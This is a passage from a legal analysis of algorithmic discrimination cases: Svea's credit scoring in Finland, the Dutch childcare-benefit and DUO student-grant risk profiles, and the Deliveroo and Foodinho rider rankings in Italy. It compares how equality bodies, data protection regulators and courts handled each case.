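The tribunal prohibited Svea from continuing or repeating the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, which the company would have to pay only if it disobeyed. Equinet reports that the amount also reflected the seriousness of the discrimination. Svea was responsible even though another company had calculated the score, because Svea had used it to refuse the loan.

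When the ombudsman first referred the complaint, the ombudsman's office said Svea had admitted making no individual assessment and relying entirely on statistics about the applicant's area. Pasi Väre, the company's country manager, told the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset that this was untrue and that the statistical forecast was only one part of an individual assessment. After the ruling, Väre said that no outside body should be able to define a lender's credit criteria. Svea said it would appeal to the administrative court but never did, so the decision became final without a higher court reviewing its reasoning.

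### Statistics about groups as a defence

Svea defended its method on economic grounds. Väre also told MTV Uutiset that the ruling concerned the whole industry, because other lenders used similar data and scoring systems.

The economic argument is serious. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a small loan, and 100 of the men and 70 of the women would fail to repay. The lender earns €10 on each repaid loan and loses €100 on each unpaid one. Lending to all the women earns it €2,300, while lending to all the men costs it €1,000. If the lender knows only the applicants' sex, its most profitable policy is to accept every woman and refuse every man.

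But to avoid that loss of €1,000, it turns away 900 men who would have repaid. The statistic about men is correct, but it is a poor basis for judging any particular man, since nine out of ten would repay. The lender could better predict who would repay by checking each person's income and debts, but that takes time and money. Svea had a weaker justification than this imaginary lender, because it already knew that this particular applicant had no recorded defaults.

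Kirsi Pimiä, then the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, accepted that statistical methods are often quick and inexpensive but said that lenders should not use them in a discriminatory way. According to AlgorithmWatch's summary of the ruling, a lender may use a score that includes the person's actual credit history. Without that history, the lender may still calculate a score but may not base the decision on it alone.

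One objection is that every credit score generalises about groups. Someone who missed a payment last year gets a lower score because other people who missed payments often did so again, even though this person may have been unlucky. If lenders could judge people only as individuals, they could not score anyone. The ruling therefore makes more sense as a rule about which generalisations are allowed. A lender may draw conclusions from a past default, which is part of the applicant's own conduct, but not from sex or mother tongue, which are legally protected characteristics, even if they predict default equally well.

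A lender might check an applicant's income and debts but also deduct points because he is a man. Under AlgorithmWatch's summary, this might be allowed, since the group statistics would no longer be the sole basis for the decision. Under the EU rules on direct discrimination, it would probably be unlawful, since the man would still be worse off because of his sex, and the accuracy of the statistics is not a general defence. The second reading seems better, because otherwise a lender could keep the discriminatory part of its score by adding a few questions about income.

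Removing sex from a score can, however, hurt the group that equality law more often helps. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, point out that a ban on using gender does not necessarily benefit women. In the example above, women are the safer customers, with a default rate of 7%. If the lender cannot see applicants' sex, it sees only 2,000 applicants with an average default rate of 8.5%. It could still lend to everyone and earn €1,300. But if the average rose above about 9%, lending to everyone would lose money, and the women might lose credit they would have received under the discriminatory policy. This does not justify refusing reliable men, but a ban redistributes credit as well as removing an unfair criterion.

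The tribunal's reasoning on place of residence is less convincing. It said that nobody can deduce a person's ability to repay from where they live, even with statistical methods. That is true if "deduce" means to know for certain about one person, but then it is also true of everything else in a credit score. As a claim about averages it is doubtful, and the Dutch equality body had accepted in the Dazure case that a postcode could be an appropriate means of estimating risk. Pimiä made a more defensible point to MTV Uutiset when she called it quite a question of values whether living in a sparsely populated area should lower a person's presumed ability to pay.

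### What the data protection decision added

The data protection case began with a complaint from another customer. GDPR Register's *Finnish Data Protection Authority started investigation upon a data subject's complaint*, a company blog post relaying a Finnish newspaper report, identifies him as an 83-year-old man who had also bought building supplies. The shop had promised to send him an invoice, but Svea called the next day to say he did not qualify for credit.

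The complaint concerned the data Svea used to assess creditworthiness and the man's right to inspect his own data. The Data Protection Ombudsman also investigated, on its own initiative, what the company told applicants about its automated system. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, republished the ombudsman's announcement. The republished announcement, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), sets out three main findings.

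The first concerned Svea's upper age limit, which barred anyone above it from getting credit, however good their finances were. The ombudsman rejected the limit because age alone does not describe a person's solvency, willingness to pay or ability to meet commitments. The ombudsman relied on Finland's Credit Information Act rather than a ban on age discrimination. Section 6 of the act, as published in the state's legal database Finlex, allows lenders to use only data that are necessary and appropriate for describing those things. Although this rule is about relevance, here it protected an older borrower whom the EU equality directives do not cover.

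The ombudsman also classified Svea's online credit service as automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR. It accepted that the decision was essential for entering into or carrying out a contract with the applicant, which is one of the article's exceptions. Svea could therefore go on deciding by computer, as long as it respected the safeguards that come with the exception. (The Court of Justice later considered when a credit score is itself such a decision.)

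Finally, Svea had not told applicants enough about its automated decisions. The ombudsman ordered it to explain to the complainant the logic of the automated decision, its role in the refusal and its consequences for him. Svea also had to rewrite its general notices, because they did not describe the logic clearly enough for applicants to understand the grounds for a decision. It had until 30 April 2019 to report the changes to its data processing. The announcement mentions no fine. Svea did not appeal, so this decision became enforceable too.

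The Data Protection Ombudsman concluded from Svea's own account that the automatic processing had not considered the applicant's financial position at all. That fits the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman's version of the disputed 2015 refusal better than Väre's. It also raises some doubt about how much the tribunal's order had changed, although the older man may have applied before the tribunal ruled.

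### The two decisions side by side

| | Tribunal, 2018 | Data Protection Ombudsman, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the case | The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, after a complaint by the refused applicant | Another applicant, by complaint; the ombudsman itself opened the inquiry into notices |
| Main evidence | The data behind the refusal, the points system, and the result for a woman or a Swedish speaker | The company's account of its automatic processing, and its notices to applicants |
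| Characteristics in the findings | Sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence | Age |
| Order | Stop the practice, with a conditional fine of €100,000 | Change the data processing, explain the decision to the complainant and improve the notices |
| Appeal | None | None |

In Finland the equality body found out how the score worked, and it did so before the GDPR applied. The data protection authority's published findings contain less detail about the model. This evidence does not fit the usual argument for combining the two laws, in which data protection law is used to find out how a system works and equality law is used to judge the results. However, the equality body was examining a simple points system, and it needed more than a year. The first applicant would have had an easier start if he had been entitled to the explanation that the second one won.

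If the tribunal had acted alone, Svea would have had to stop using the discriminatory score, but it would not have been ordered to explain its decisions to applicants. The upper age limit might also have stayed in place, since the tribunal's case concerned a man who was disadvantaged partly because he was young. Finnish equality law could probably have dealt with the limit too, but somebody would have had to bring another case.

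A data protection decision alone would have left out sex, language and place of residence, which the ombudsman's published findings do not mention. Neither sex nor mother tongue is special category data under the GDPR. The ombudsman could have extended its argument about age to both, because neither describes a person's solvency. But it would still have found only that Svea had used irrelevant data, whereas the tribunal established that the company had treated a man worse because of his personal characteristics.

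The authorities do not seem to have coordinated. The data protection ombudsman's announcement cites the tribunal's decision by number but describes no joint inquiry or exchange of evidence. After the tribunal's ruling, Pimiä said her office planned to examine other consumer lenders and work more closely with the authorities that supervise them.

Financial supervisors can put pressure on a lender. Sweden's supervisor, Finansinspektionen, examined whether Svea's credit assessments complied with Swedish consumer credit law. In June 2022, it reprimanded Svea Bank, which had taken over the company in a merger, and fined it 45 million kronor, or about €4 million (*Anmärkning och sanktionsavgift*, 2022). The fine was roughly 40 times the amount the Finnish tribunal had threatened. In Finland, Xenidis was still recommending in December 2025 that the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman and the Data Protection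 Ombudsman cooperate more closely on algorithmic discrimination, because their cases may overlap.

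## Dutch childcare benefits and student grants: discrimination found by a data regulator

Two Dutch public bodies used risk scores to decide whose claims to check. The tax administration's benefits office scored parents who claimed childcare benefit, and DUO, the agency that pays student grants, scored students who said they had left their parents' home. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that both systems were discriminatory, whereas the Finnish Data Protection Ombudsman had found Svea's age limit irrelevant without calling it discrimination. The childcare model used nationality directly. DUO's criteria did not include origin, but students with a migration background still faced more checks.

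### How the childcare model chose whom to check

In 2020 about 583,000 Dutch households received childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of nurseries and registered childminders. The benefits office pays in advance based on what parents report and settles the amount later, so it can easily pay too much. Political pressure to find fraud grew after a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

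The data protection authority's investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020), gives the most detailed account of what the office did next. From 2013 the office ran a self-learning model that compared each application with earlier correct and incorrect ones. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the nursery, and produced a score between 0 and 1. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, in principle all those above 0.8, but could not see which indicators had produced the score. A high score could delay payment, and the parents usually had to send in evidence.

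One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, though never enough by itself to trigger a check. The model counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018 because, it said, retraining the model had shown that nationality no longer helped to predict errors.

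If a check led the office to decide that parents had received too much, the law at the time required it to reclaim the full amount. The office could also label parents as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", which ruled out a repayment plan based on what they could afford. For years it applied this label automatically to parents whose debts exceeded a certain sum. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label, and a later sample suggested that it was unjustified in about 94% of cases. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Xenidis cites the affair as an example of how hard it is for wrongly accused people to find out why a system has classified them as fraudsters.

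### Why the authority called the processing discriminatory

Outsiders prompted the investigation. According to the tax news site Nextens, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax administration was keeping parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents, nearly all of foreign origin, lost their childcare benefit.

When the authority asked about this in July 2017, the tax administration replied that it had no data on second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not select people for checks by nationality. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that this reply had been incorrect or incomplete. By then the authority had started to use its stronger powers. It made four written demands for information, visited two offices, questioned staff, examined the computer systems and obtained eight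 of the model's scorecards, which list the indicators and the points for each. Equality bodies that can only request information would have had to rely on the 2017 reply.

The authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, first considered whether nationality is special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR, and concluded that it normally is not. Nationality is a legal tie to a state and at most a weak indication of ethnic origin, since a Dutch citizen may have any ethnic origin. It can become special category data if an organisation combines it with, for example, a birthplace or a photograph, or if the organisation intends to distinguish by ethnic origin or could reasonably foresee that it would. The authority found no sign of either, so Article 9 did not apply.

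Article 22, on solely automated decisions, did not apply to the model either, because an employee reviewed every application it selected. That left the general principles in Article 5, which require organisations to process data lawfully and fairly.

The office could lawfully use nationality only if this was necessary for its public task. Nationality is relevant to childcare benefit because foreigners must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to receive it. But the indicator was a poor measure of lawful residence. A German registered in Utrecht is entitled to the benefit, yet the model scored her the same as someone with no right to stay. The office could have used an indicator that combined nationality with municipal registration or a valid residence permit. Because this would have been less intrusive and more accurate, the authority held that the existing indicator was unnecessary and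 therefore unlawful.

The authority then turned to fairness. The GDPR does not define the word, although its preamble does mention preventing discriminatory effects when organisations profile people. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens interpreted it to mean, at a minimum, that processing must not conflict with fundamental principles of law, including the ban on discrimination. It took the content of that ban from the Dutch constitution and human rights treaties, which have open lists of grounds, and not from the EU equality directives, which exclude nationality. Processing is discriminatory, and so unfair, if four conditions are met:

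1. The people compared are in sufficiently similar situations.
2. The organisation distinguishes between them.
3. The distinction puts some of them at a disadvantage.
4. It has no reasonable and objective justification, either because it serves no legitimate aim or because it is out of proportion to that aim.

The model gave foreign applicants higher scores than Dutch applicants in similar situations, which made them more likely to be checked. The office had to justify this difference under European human rights case law and under the GDPR, which requires organisations to be able to show that they comply. It could not justify the difference because the better indicator had been available. The authority therefore found that the processing had been discriminatory from at least March 2016, the date of the oldest records, until October 2018.

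The authority came to the same conclusion about the office's searches for organised fraud. In July 2013 an employee ordered a monthly count of applications by nationality, to spot sudden increases. The authority could not establish how long this went on, because the employee had deleted the results, citing the GDPR. In early 2014 the office also retrieved the details of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied since January 2013, and did the same for Bulgarian applicants over a seven-month period. The office analysed the Ghanaian group and found no connection between nationality and abuse. The authority called these two searches "extremely" improper.

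Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) imposed a fine in a decision dated 25 November. The trade magazine Computable reported that the minister of finance, who is legally responsible for the tax administration's data, had to pay €2.75 million. The tax administration had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it should have erased in January 2014. In a letter to parliament that December, the junior finance minister, Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), said they had already endorsed the authority's conclusions in 2020.

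In April 2022 the authority imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over the tax administration's fraud register, which listed nearly 250,000 people, some of them only suspects. Because one part of the state pays such fines to another, they serve mainly as a public reprimand, and the parents receive none of the money.

### What the equality body's statistics added

The authority had shown that the model used nationality. It had not measured how often the office checked people of different origins, and it said it had too little evidence of racial discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), the country's equality body, took up that question after several dozen parents complained from December 2020 onwards. It published the results in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*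 (2022).

The institute demanded data on everyone who had received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) and 2018 (664,036 people). Its researchers analysed the data at the tax administration, on the administration's own laptops. They counted people as having a foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, had a second nationality besides the Dutch one, or had immigrated after 1 January 1989. Everyone else counted as being of Dutch origin. The researchers then compared how often the two groups faced checks, received the label of intent or gross negligence, or appeared in the fraud register:

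| Check or label | Dutch origin, 2014 | Foreign origin, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the risk model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selected because the benefit was high | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Investigated by the organised-fraud team | 0.07% | 1.05% | 16.10 | Team no longer active |
| Any check, including those at the final award | 11.03% | 21.38% | 2.19 | 1.33 |
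| Labelled "intent or gross negligence" | 0.48% | 3.25% | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| In the fraud register at any time | 1.59% | 7.82% | 5.25 | 3.90 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of selection in two groups, meaning the number of people selected divided by the number not selected. In 2014, the odds of being selected for any check were 0.272 for people of foreign origin (21.38 divided by 78.62) and 0.124 for people of Dutch origin, a ratio of 2.19. College voor de Rechten van de Mens describes this as being selected 2.19 times more often, which slightly overstates the gap, because the share of people selected was 1.94 times as high (21.38% compared with 11.03%). For the rarer checks, the odds ratio and the ratio of the shares are almost the same. The risk model selected about 27 per 1,000 people of foreign origin and 3 per 1,000 of Dutch origin.

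The groups are too large for chance to be a plausible explanation of the gaps. The gaps also remained when the institute compared only people of the same sex, with similar numbers of children, or with the same type of childcare. The figures for the label are less reliable, because the researchers had to search for it in officials' free-text notes.

The model counted people with two nationalities as Dutch, so the nationality indicator could not have raised their scores. Yet in 2014 the model selected 1.43% of them, against 0.43% of everyone else. Other indicators must have caused the difference, and some of them probably acted as proxies for origin. Deleting the nationality indicator earlier would therefore have left part of the problem in place.

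The data protection authority found discrimination by nationality but not by race. The institute, however, treated a difference between people of Dutch and foreign origin as a distinction based on race, which Dutch equality law defines to include skin colour, descent and national or ethnic origin. The institute had a practical reason to settle the point. In the field of social benefits, Dutch equality law covers only race, so the institute would have had no power to hear the complaints if the affair had been purely about nationality.

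The classification is open to dispute under EU law. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had asked a customer born outside the EU and the Nordic countries for extra proof of identity. The Court of Justice found no ethnic discrimination, partly because country of birth alone does not determine ethnic origin. Some lawyers conclude that a claimant must show a disadvantage for a particular ethnic group, and that "foreigners" as a whole are not one. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens replied that *Jyske Finans* concerned a different comparison and that Dutch law protects people beyond the EU minimum. An equality body in a country that provides only the minimum protection might not have been able to give the same answer.

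### What the parents could do with the figures

The institute found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, and it applied that presumption to every individual complaint. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a claimant can rely on statistics that show either a considerable difference or a smaller one that persists over a long period. The institute judged an odds ratio of 3.52 considerable. With two groups of equal size, that ratio would mean that 78 of every 100 people selected were of foreign origin. The gap was much smaller for checks at the final award, so the institute relied on persistence there, although two years of data are limited evidence that a difference has lasted.

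This shifted the burden of proof from the parents, none of whom could have calculated the rates alone, to the tax administration. To answer each complaint, the administration had to prove that factors unrelated to origin had caused the difference or show that its methods were objectively justified.

The institute left those questions, and the question of direct discrimination, to separate rulings on each complaint. Its rulings are not binding and it cannot award damages. Compensation comes from a government recovery scheme, which successive cabinets have continued since the government resigned in 2021. The scheme pays recognised victims at least €30,000 whether or not their origin played a part, so for most families the finding of discrimination has been a form of recognition and has had little effect on how much they receive. Statistics Netherlands found that nearly half of the recognised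 victims were born abroad.

### Student grants: three criteria that looked neutral

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a higher grant than those who live at home, so some register at a relative's or friend's address without moving there. From 2012 DUO decided whom to investigate using a risk profile, which was a short list of rules written by officials, not a self-learning model. Students got a higher risk score if they were younger, were in vocational education rather than at university, or were registered close to their parents' home. Staff used the scores to choose addresses for home visits, and students who failed the check had to repay money and were often fined.

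Each rule has some logic. It is easier for a student to falsely register at an address two streets from the parental home than at one across the country. But students with a migration background are more often in vocational education, and they may have reasons other than fraud to live near their parents. When a system combines several criteria, small differences between groups can compound.

Suppose an agency visits every vocational student who lives near their parents. Out of 1,000 students of Dutch origin, 300 are in vocational education and a fifth of those live near their parents, so the agency visits 60. Out of 1,000 students with a migration background, 500 are in vocational education and two fifths of those live near their parents, so it visits 200. Students with a migration background are 1.7 times as likely to be in vocational education, and those who are in it are twice as likely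 to live near their parents. Together, the two criteria lead to 3.3 times as many visits. If one in ten of the students visited in each group is cheating, the agency visits 54 honest students of Dutch origin and 180 honest students with a migration background.

DUO did not notice such a pattern, and it did not record students' origin. In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that lawyers defending accused students had found that nearly all their clients had a migration background. This was a warning sign but weak evidence, since students who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest. The education minister suspended the profile and ordered an inquiry. The minister apologised in March 2024, after the inquiry found indirect discrimination.

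National statistics then supplied better evidence. Statistics Netherlands, which does hold data on where people and their parents were born, matched these with DUO's files and released only totals for groups. The non-profit organisation Algorithm Audit used the totals to examine the profile across more than 250,000 students. Those with a non-European migration background were more likely to have a high risk score and more likely to be selected for a home visit. The method made it possible to measure the effect without giving DUO or the auditors any individual student's origin. (The rules on using ethnicity data for such tests come up again in the case of a Dutch dating app.)

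In November 2024, the data protection authority concluded that DUO had distinguished between students by education, age and distance without an objective justification, and that the profile was therefore discriminatory and unlawful. On the same day, the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students, an average of about €6,000 each. It decided to return repayments and fines without checking whether each student had broken the rules. Some students who cheated will benefit, but the state would otherwise have had to rely on evidence it had collected through discriminatory selection.

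DUO's students got a clearer remedy than the childcare parents because the harm was easier to undo. The agency knew which students it had selected and how much each had paid. Repaying the parents could not restore the jobs, homes or relationships that many had lost over their debts.

### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

In both affairs, people were disadvantaged because of characteristics that the EU equality directives do not list as protected grounds, at least outside work. The organisation's possible defences depend on whether a court treats the use of such a proxy for a protected ground as direct or indirect discrimination. The leading case is *CHEZ* (C-83/14), which the Court of Justice decided in 2015.

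CHEZ, an electricity company in Bulgaria, normally placed customers' meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In a mostly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa, it put them on poles six or seven metres high, where customers could not read them. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma herself, complained of ethnic discrimination.

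CHEZ had used a place and not an ethnic origin as its criterion, but the Court of Justice held that the practice would still be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the inhabitants. The court left that question to the Bulgarian court but pointed to facts that might suggest such reasons. The company had blamed the damage mainly on Roma people in other proceedings, it offered no proof of damage in this district because it considered the problem common knowledge, and it applied the practice to everyone there for years, whatever their own conduct.

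If the Bulgarian court found no such reasons, the practice would still be indirect discrimination unless CHEZ could justify it. CHEZ would have to show that no less harmful measure could have protected the network, and that the harm to the residents was not excessive. The Court of Justice doubted that CHEZ could show the latter, since the practice was offensive and stigmatising. It also allowed the shopkeeper to rely on the directive, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. An honest student of Dutch origin might try a similar argument if a biased profile selected them for a visit.

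A proxy that coincides with the protected ground can also lead to direct discrimination, even without evidence of what the decision-maker thought. In *Hay* (2013), a French bank gave benefits to employees who married, when same-sex couples could not marry in France. The Court of Justice found direct discrimination based on sexual orientation, because no employee with a same-sex partner could meet the condition. Few features that algorithms use match a protected group so exactly.

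DUO's criteria fall well short of such a match. Many students of Dutch origin attend vocational colleges and live near their parents, and no evidence has emerged that officials chose the criteria with ethnic origin in mind. The case therefore fits indirect discrimination. DUO could in principle have defended the profile by showing that the criteria identified fraud well and that no fairer method was available, but it had no such evidence. If an official had added the distance rule in the belief that migrant families cheat in this way, that would point to direct discrimination under *CHEZ*, even if the profile and its results were the same.

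The Dutch institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, recounts a case of this type that it decided in 2016. Four men of Somali and Ethiopian origin complained that a municipality had investigated them for benefit fraud because of where they came from. The institute found nothing to suggest this for three of them. In the fourth man's file, an investigator had written that people from the Somali community were known to claim Dutch benefits while living in England. The man did have family in England, but the institute found direct discrimination because the municipality might not have opened the inquiry if he had not been Somali.

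Self-learning models are harder to fit into this scheme because they give more weight to whatever correlated with errors in the past, without the written prejudice an investigator might leave. Lawyers can examine the reasons of the people who chose the data, approved the indicators or kept the model running after learning of its effects. But knowing about an effect does not mean wanting it, so most such cases will probably count as indirect discrimination.

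Technical tests can at least show whether a model works differently for different groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes one that measures how much each feature contributed to each decision. A second program then predicts people's protected characteristics from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently, even if a penalty on one feature cancels out a bonus on another and leaves overall selection rates equal. Such a result would help a claimant to show that a model relies on proxies, but it would not show why anyone chose them, which is decisive under *CHEZ*.

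### Should a data regulator decide what discrimination is?

The first argument in favour is the authority's powers. In the childcare affair, it received a misleading answer but kept investigating and obtained the scorecards that disproved that answer. It can open a case on a tip, so no parent had to prove anything. It can also impose fines and issue orders, whereas the Dutch equality body's rulings are not binding.

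The authority's legal test is also broader. The institute could consider only race in this field, but the authority could condemn the use of nationality as such. In the DUO case it went further and condemned the use of type of education and distance from the parental home, which are not protected grounds. If fairness under the GDPR forbids any unjustified distinction, it could also protect people whom equality law leaves out, such as those treated worse because of their house number or web browser.

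Speed is a weaker argument for relying on the data regulator than its supporters suggest. The authority received its first tip in April 2017, reported in July 2020 and imposed the fine in November 2021, more than four and a half years after the tip. The institute took 21 months from the first complaints to its statistical report, although it could build on the authority's findings. In the DUO affair, the minister had suspended the profile and apologised before the authority reached its conclusion.

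Critics fear that a data regulator will apply a weaker test than equality law, and the 2020 report partly supports that concern. On race, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked whether the office had intended to distinguish by ethnic origin or could have foreseen that it would. Those questions are reasonable when deciding whether nationality is special category data, but indirect discrimination requires neither intention nor foresight. The authority used its answer about special category data to decide the discrimination question too, and did not compare selection rates. Two years later the institute compared them and found that the model had selected people of foreign origin about eight times as often as others.

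The authority was also inconsistent about how strong a justification the office needed. It cited the European Court of Human Rights for the rule that only "very weighty reasons" can justify a difference based on nationality, but it applied that standard only to the Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches. For the risk model it asked for an ordinary objective justification. The office failed even this easier test, so the inconsistency didn't change the outcome, but the choice of standard might matter in a closer case.

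The test's breadth is also a problem. Almost any system for choosing whom to check will meet the first three conditions, because it distinguishes between similar applicants and puts some of them at a disadvantage. The outcome then depends on the justification, so the regulator must judge whether each criterion in a fraud profile is good enough. Equality law limits this kind of review to grounds on which people have historically been excluded. If "discrimination" comes to cover every badly supported criterion, the word may lose some of its force for people who were treated worse because of their origin.

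The authority's partial answer is to be stricter about some distinctions than others. Its 2020 report accepts that states have more freedom to distinguish by place of residence than by nationality, especially in social security. DUO could have used that freedom if it had tested its profile and shown that it worked. Data protection law clearly allows a regulator to demand such evidence, since organisations have to show that they need the data they use.

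It seems right for a data protection authority to decide that processing is discriminatory, because it would be odd to ignore discrimination when judging whether processing is fair. But the authority should apply the whole discrimination test, including the comparison of effects that equality bodies and courts use. In the childcare affair, the parents needed findings from both the authority and the institute. The authority established what was in the model, while the institute established whom the office had checked and gave each complainant a presumption of discrimination.

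## Italian delivery riders: a union lawsuit and a regulator's fines

In the Dutch cases, individuals built on public authorities' findings of discrimination, but in Italy trade unions went to court themselves. In December 2019 they sued the food delivery company Deliveroo under equality law, without naming any particular victim. Italy's data protection authority had inspected Deliveroo and its competitor Foodinho, which belongs to the Spanish company Glovo, in summer 2019. The court found that Deliveroo had discriminated, and the authority found that neither company had taken adequate steps to prevent discrimination.

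### How a missed shift cost a rider later work

Deliveroo's riders in Italy had self-employed contracts and received their orders through an app. Each week the company estimated how many riders it would need and opened a matching number of shifts for booking. Riders with the highest scores could book from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m., so the later groups had to choose from the remaining shifts.

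Purificato (2021) describes the two parts of the score in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*. A rider's "reliability" fell if they booked a shift and did not log in within 15 minutes of its start. Their "participation" depended on how often they were available on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings, the busiest times. The statistics covered the last 14 working days.

Suppose Deliveroo offers 40 weekend dinner shifts, and the 12 riders in the 11 o'clock group take three each. The 12 riders in the 3 o'clock group then share the remaining four. One Friday a rider from the first group has flu and cannot log in. The rider drops to the second group, and someone else moves up. The next weekend they can expect a third of a dinner shift instead of three. At €30 a shift, they lose about €80, on top of Friday's pay. Working fewer weekend evenings also lowers their participation, which makes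 it harder to get back into the first group.

A rider who joined a strike that Friday or stayed at home to watch football would lose just as much. The unions called the algorithm "blind" because it ignored the reason for an absence. They complained mainly about strikes, but also about illness and the care of young children.

Accounts differ on how late riders could cancel a shift without penalty. Purificato describes a 24-hour deadline, while Deliveroo told the data protection authority's inspectors that riders could cancel at any time before the shift began. Even the more generous rule would not help a rider who had an accident on the way to work. It would also be of little use to strikers, because other riders could take the cancelled shifts. Purificato notes that platforms keep more riders than they need so they can replace strikers at short notice.

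### The Bologna judgment

On 31 December 2020 the labour court in Bologna upheld a claim by three local unions belonging to CGIL, a large Italian union confederation. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e tutela dei lavoratori* (Borzaga and Mazzetti, 2022) classifies the discrimination the court found as indirect and collective.

The riders' contracts could have been an obstacle, since much of labour law protects only employees. But an Italian law that took effect six weeks before the unions sued had extended the ban on discrimination to self-employed delivery riders, including their access to the platform. The judge also relied on the decree that implements the EU's 2000 directive on equality at work, which covers self-employment. Because these equality rules applied to self-employed riders, the court did not have to decide whether the riders were really employees. By contrast, in February 2021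 a court in Florence refused to let unions use the ordinary procedure against anti-union conduct in a case against Deliveroo, because of how the court classified the riders' work.

The choice of protected ground is more open to dispute. Neither the directive nor the Italian decree lists union membership or strikes. The court treated them as a matter of "belief", which both texts list next to religion. Italy's Supreme Court had accepted in January 2020 that "belief" covers union membership and activities. Purificato agrees, partly because the European Court of Human Rights links the freedom to join or not join a union to personal opinions. Some Italian scholars objected that the decree's wording ties belief to religion.

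The EU's Court of Justice has since made the broad reading harder to defend as EU law. In *WABE* (2021) it held that "religion or belief" is a single ground covering religious, philosophical or spiritual belief, and distinguished it from political or other opinions. Italian courts may still give more protection under national law, but unions elsewhere cannot count on the directive to support a similar claim.

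The unions could shift the burden of proof using only the rules of the score, which showed that riders who booked a shift and then went on strike would lose points for missing it. They did not need refusal rates like those in the lender example.

Once the burden of proof had shifted to Deliveroo, its secrecy weakened its case. The company did not show in detail how the algorithm calculated the score, and the judge held that this ruled out a closer examination of its defence. The judge also noted that Deliveroo already excused some absences, such as those caused by a fault in the app. A delivery company has a legitimate interest in knowing who will turn up, but Deliveroo could hardly argue that it was unable to consider the reasons for absences when it sometimes did so.

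The court ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision on its website and in a national newspaper, and to pay the unions damages. *Bologna Labour Court held a previously used algorithm of a platform company*, by the International Organisation of Employers, puts the damages at €50,000. It also reports an order to modify the algorithm, which Purificato does not mention. Such an order would have had little effect on the ranking, because Deliveroo had stopped using it on 2 November 2020.

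### Suing without a victim

Deliveroo objected that the unions had no right to sue. The Italian decree lets organisations bring a case of collective discrimination if nobody can directly and immediately identify the people affected. The court found that the case met this condition, because the system harmed every rider who took part in a strike or might want to. It also found that the unions represented the interest at stake, because their statutes commit them to fighting discrimination at work.

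EU law allows states to let organisations bring discrimination claims without a complainant, but does not require it. The equality directives require states only to let organisations support or represent a complainant who agrees to it. In the leading case, *Feryn* (C-54/07), the Court of Justice held that states may go further, as Belgium had done. The Belgian equality body had sued a firm that installed doors after a director said publicly that it could not hire immigrants as fitters because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court reasoned that such a statement is likely to deter people from applying, so the most effective discrimination may leave no rejected applicants.

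The statement was also enough to shift the burden of proof to Feryn, which then had to show that its actual recruitment practice was different. The court added that penalties must be effective even without a victim, and suggested an injunction, damages for the organisation that sued, or publication of the judgment at the employer's expense. The Bologna remedy closely resembles these penalties.

In April 2020 the Court of Justice applied this approach to the Italian decree. An association had sued a lawyer for saying on the radio that their firm would not hire gay people, and the court accepted that Italy could allow the claim.

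The reasoning about deterrence applies to Deliveroo's score. A rider who knows that they will lose the following weekend's shifts if they strike may decide not to join. That rider keeps a perfect score, so the harm would not show up in the company's data or in a list of complainants.

However, the riders had different interests. Those in the 11 o'clock group benefited from the ranking, and some may have thought it fair. A union's statutes are weak evidence that it speaks for those riders. This matters less in a claim about the right to strike, which every rider has, than in a dispute about how to share out shifts.

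### What the data protection authority found in 2021

The authority, Garante Privacy, opened both investigations on its own initiative. Its inspectors visited the companies' offices, questioned staff and looked directly into the computer systems. Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) sets out the first decision, dated 10 June, and Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021) the second, dated 22 July:

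| | Foodinho | Deliveroo |
|---|---|---|
| Riders affected | 18,684 | About 8,000 |
| How often the system recorded a rider's position | Every 15 seconds | Every 12 seconds |
| How long the company kept maps of routes | 10 months | 6 months |
| Data protection impact assessment | None that met the requirements | None |
| Fine | €2.6 million | €2.5 million |

Foodinho also let riders with high scores see the calendar early. It told the authority that it left some places in every shift open to all riders, but did not say how many. Its privacy notice stated that it made no automated decisions and created no profiles, but the inspection found that it did both. In an unsigned risk assessment, the section on measures to reduce risks contained only "N/A".

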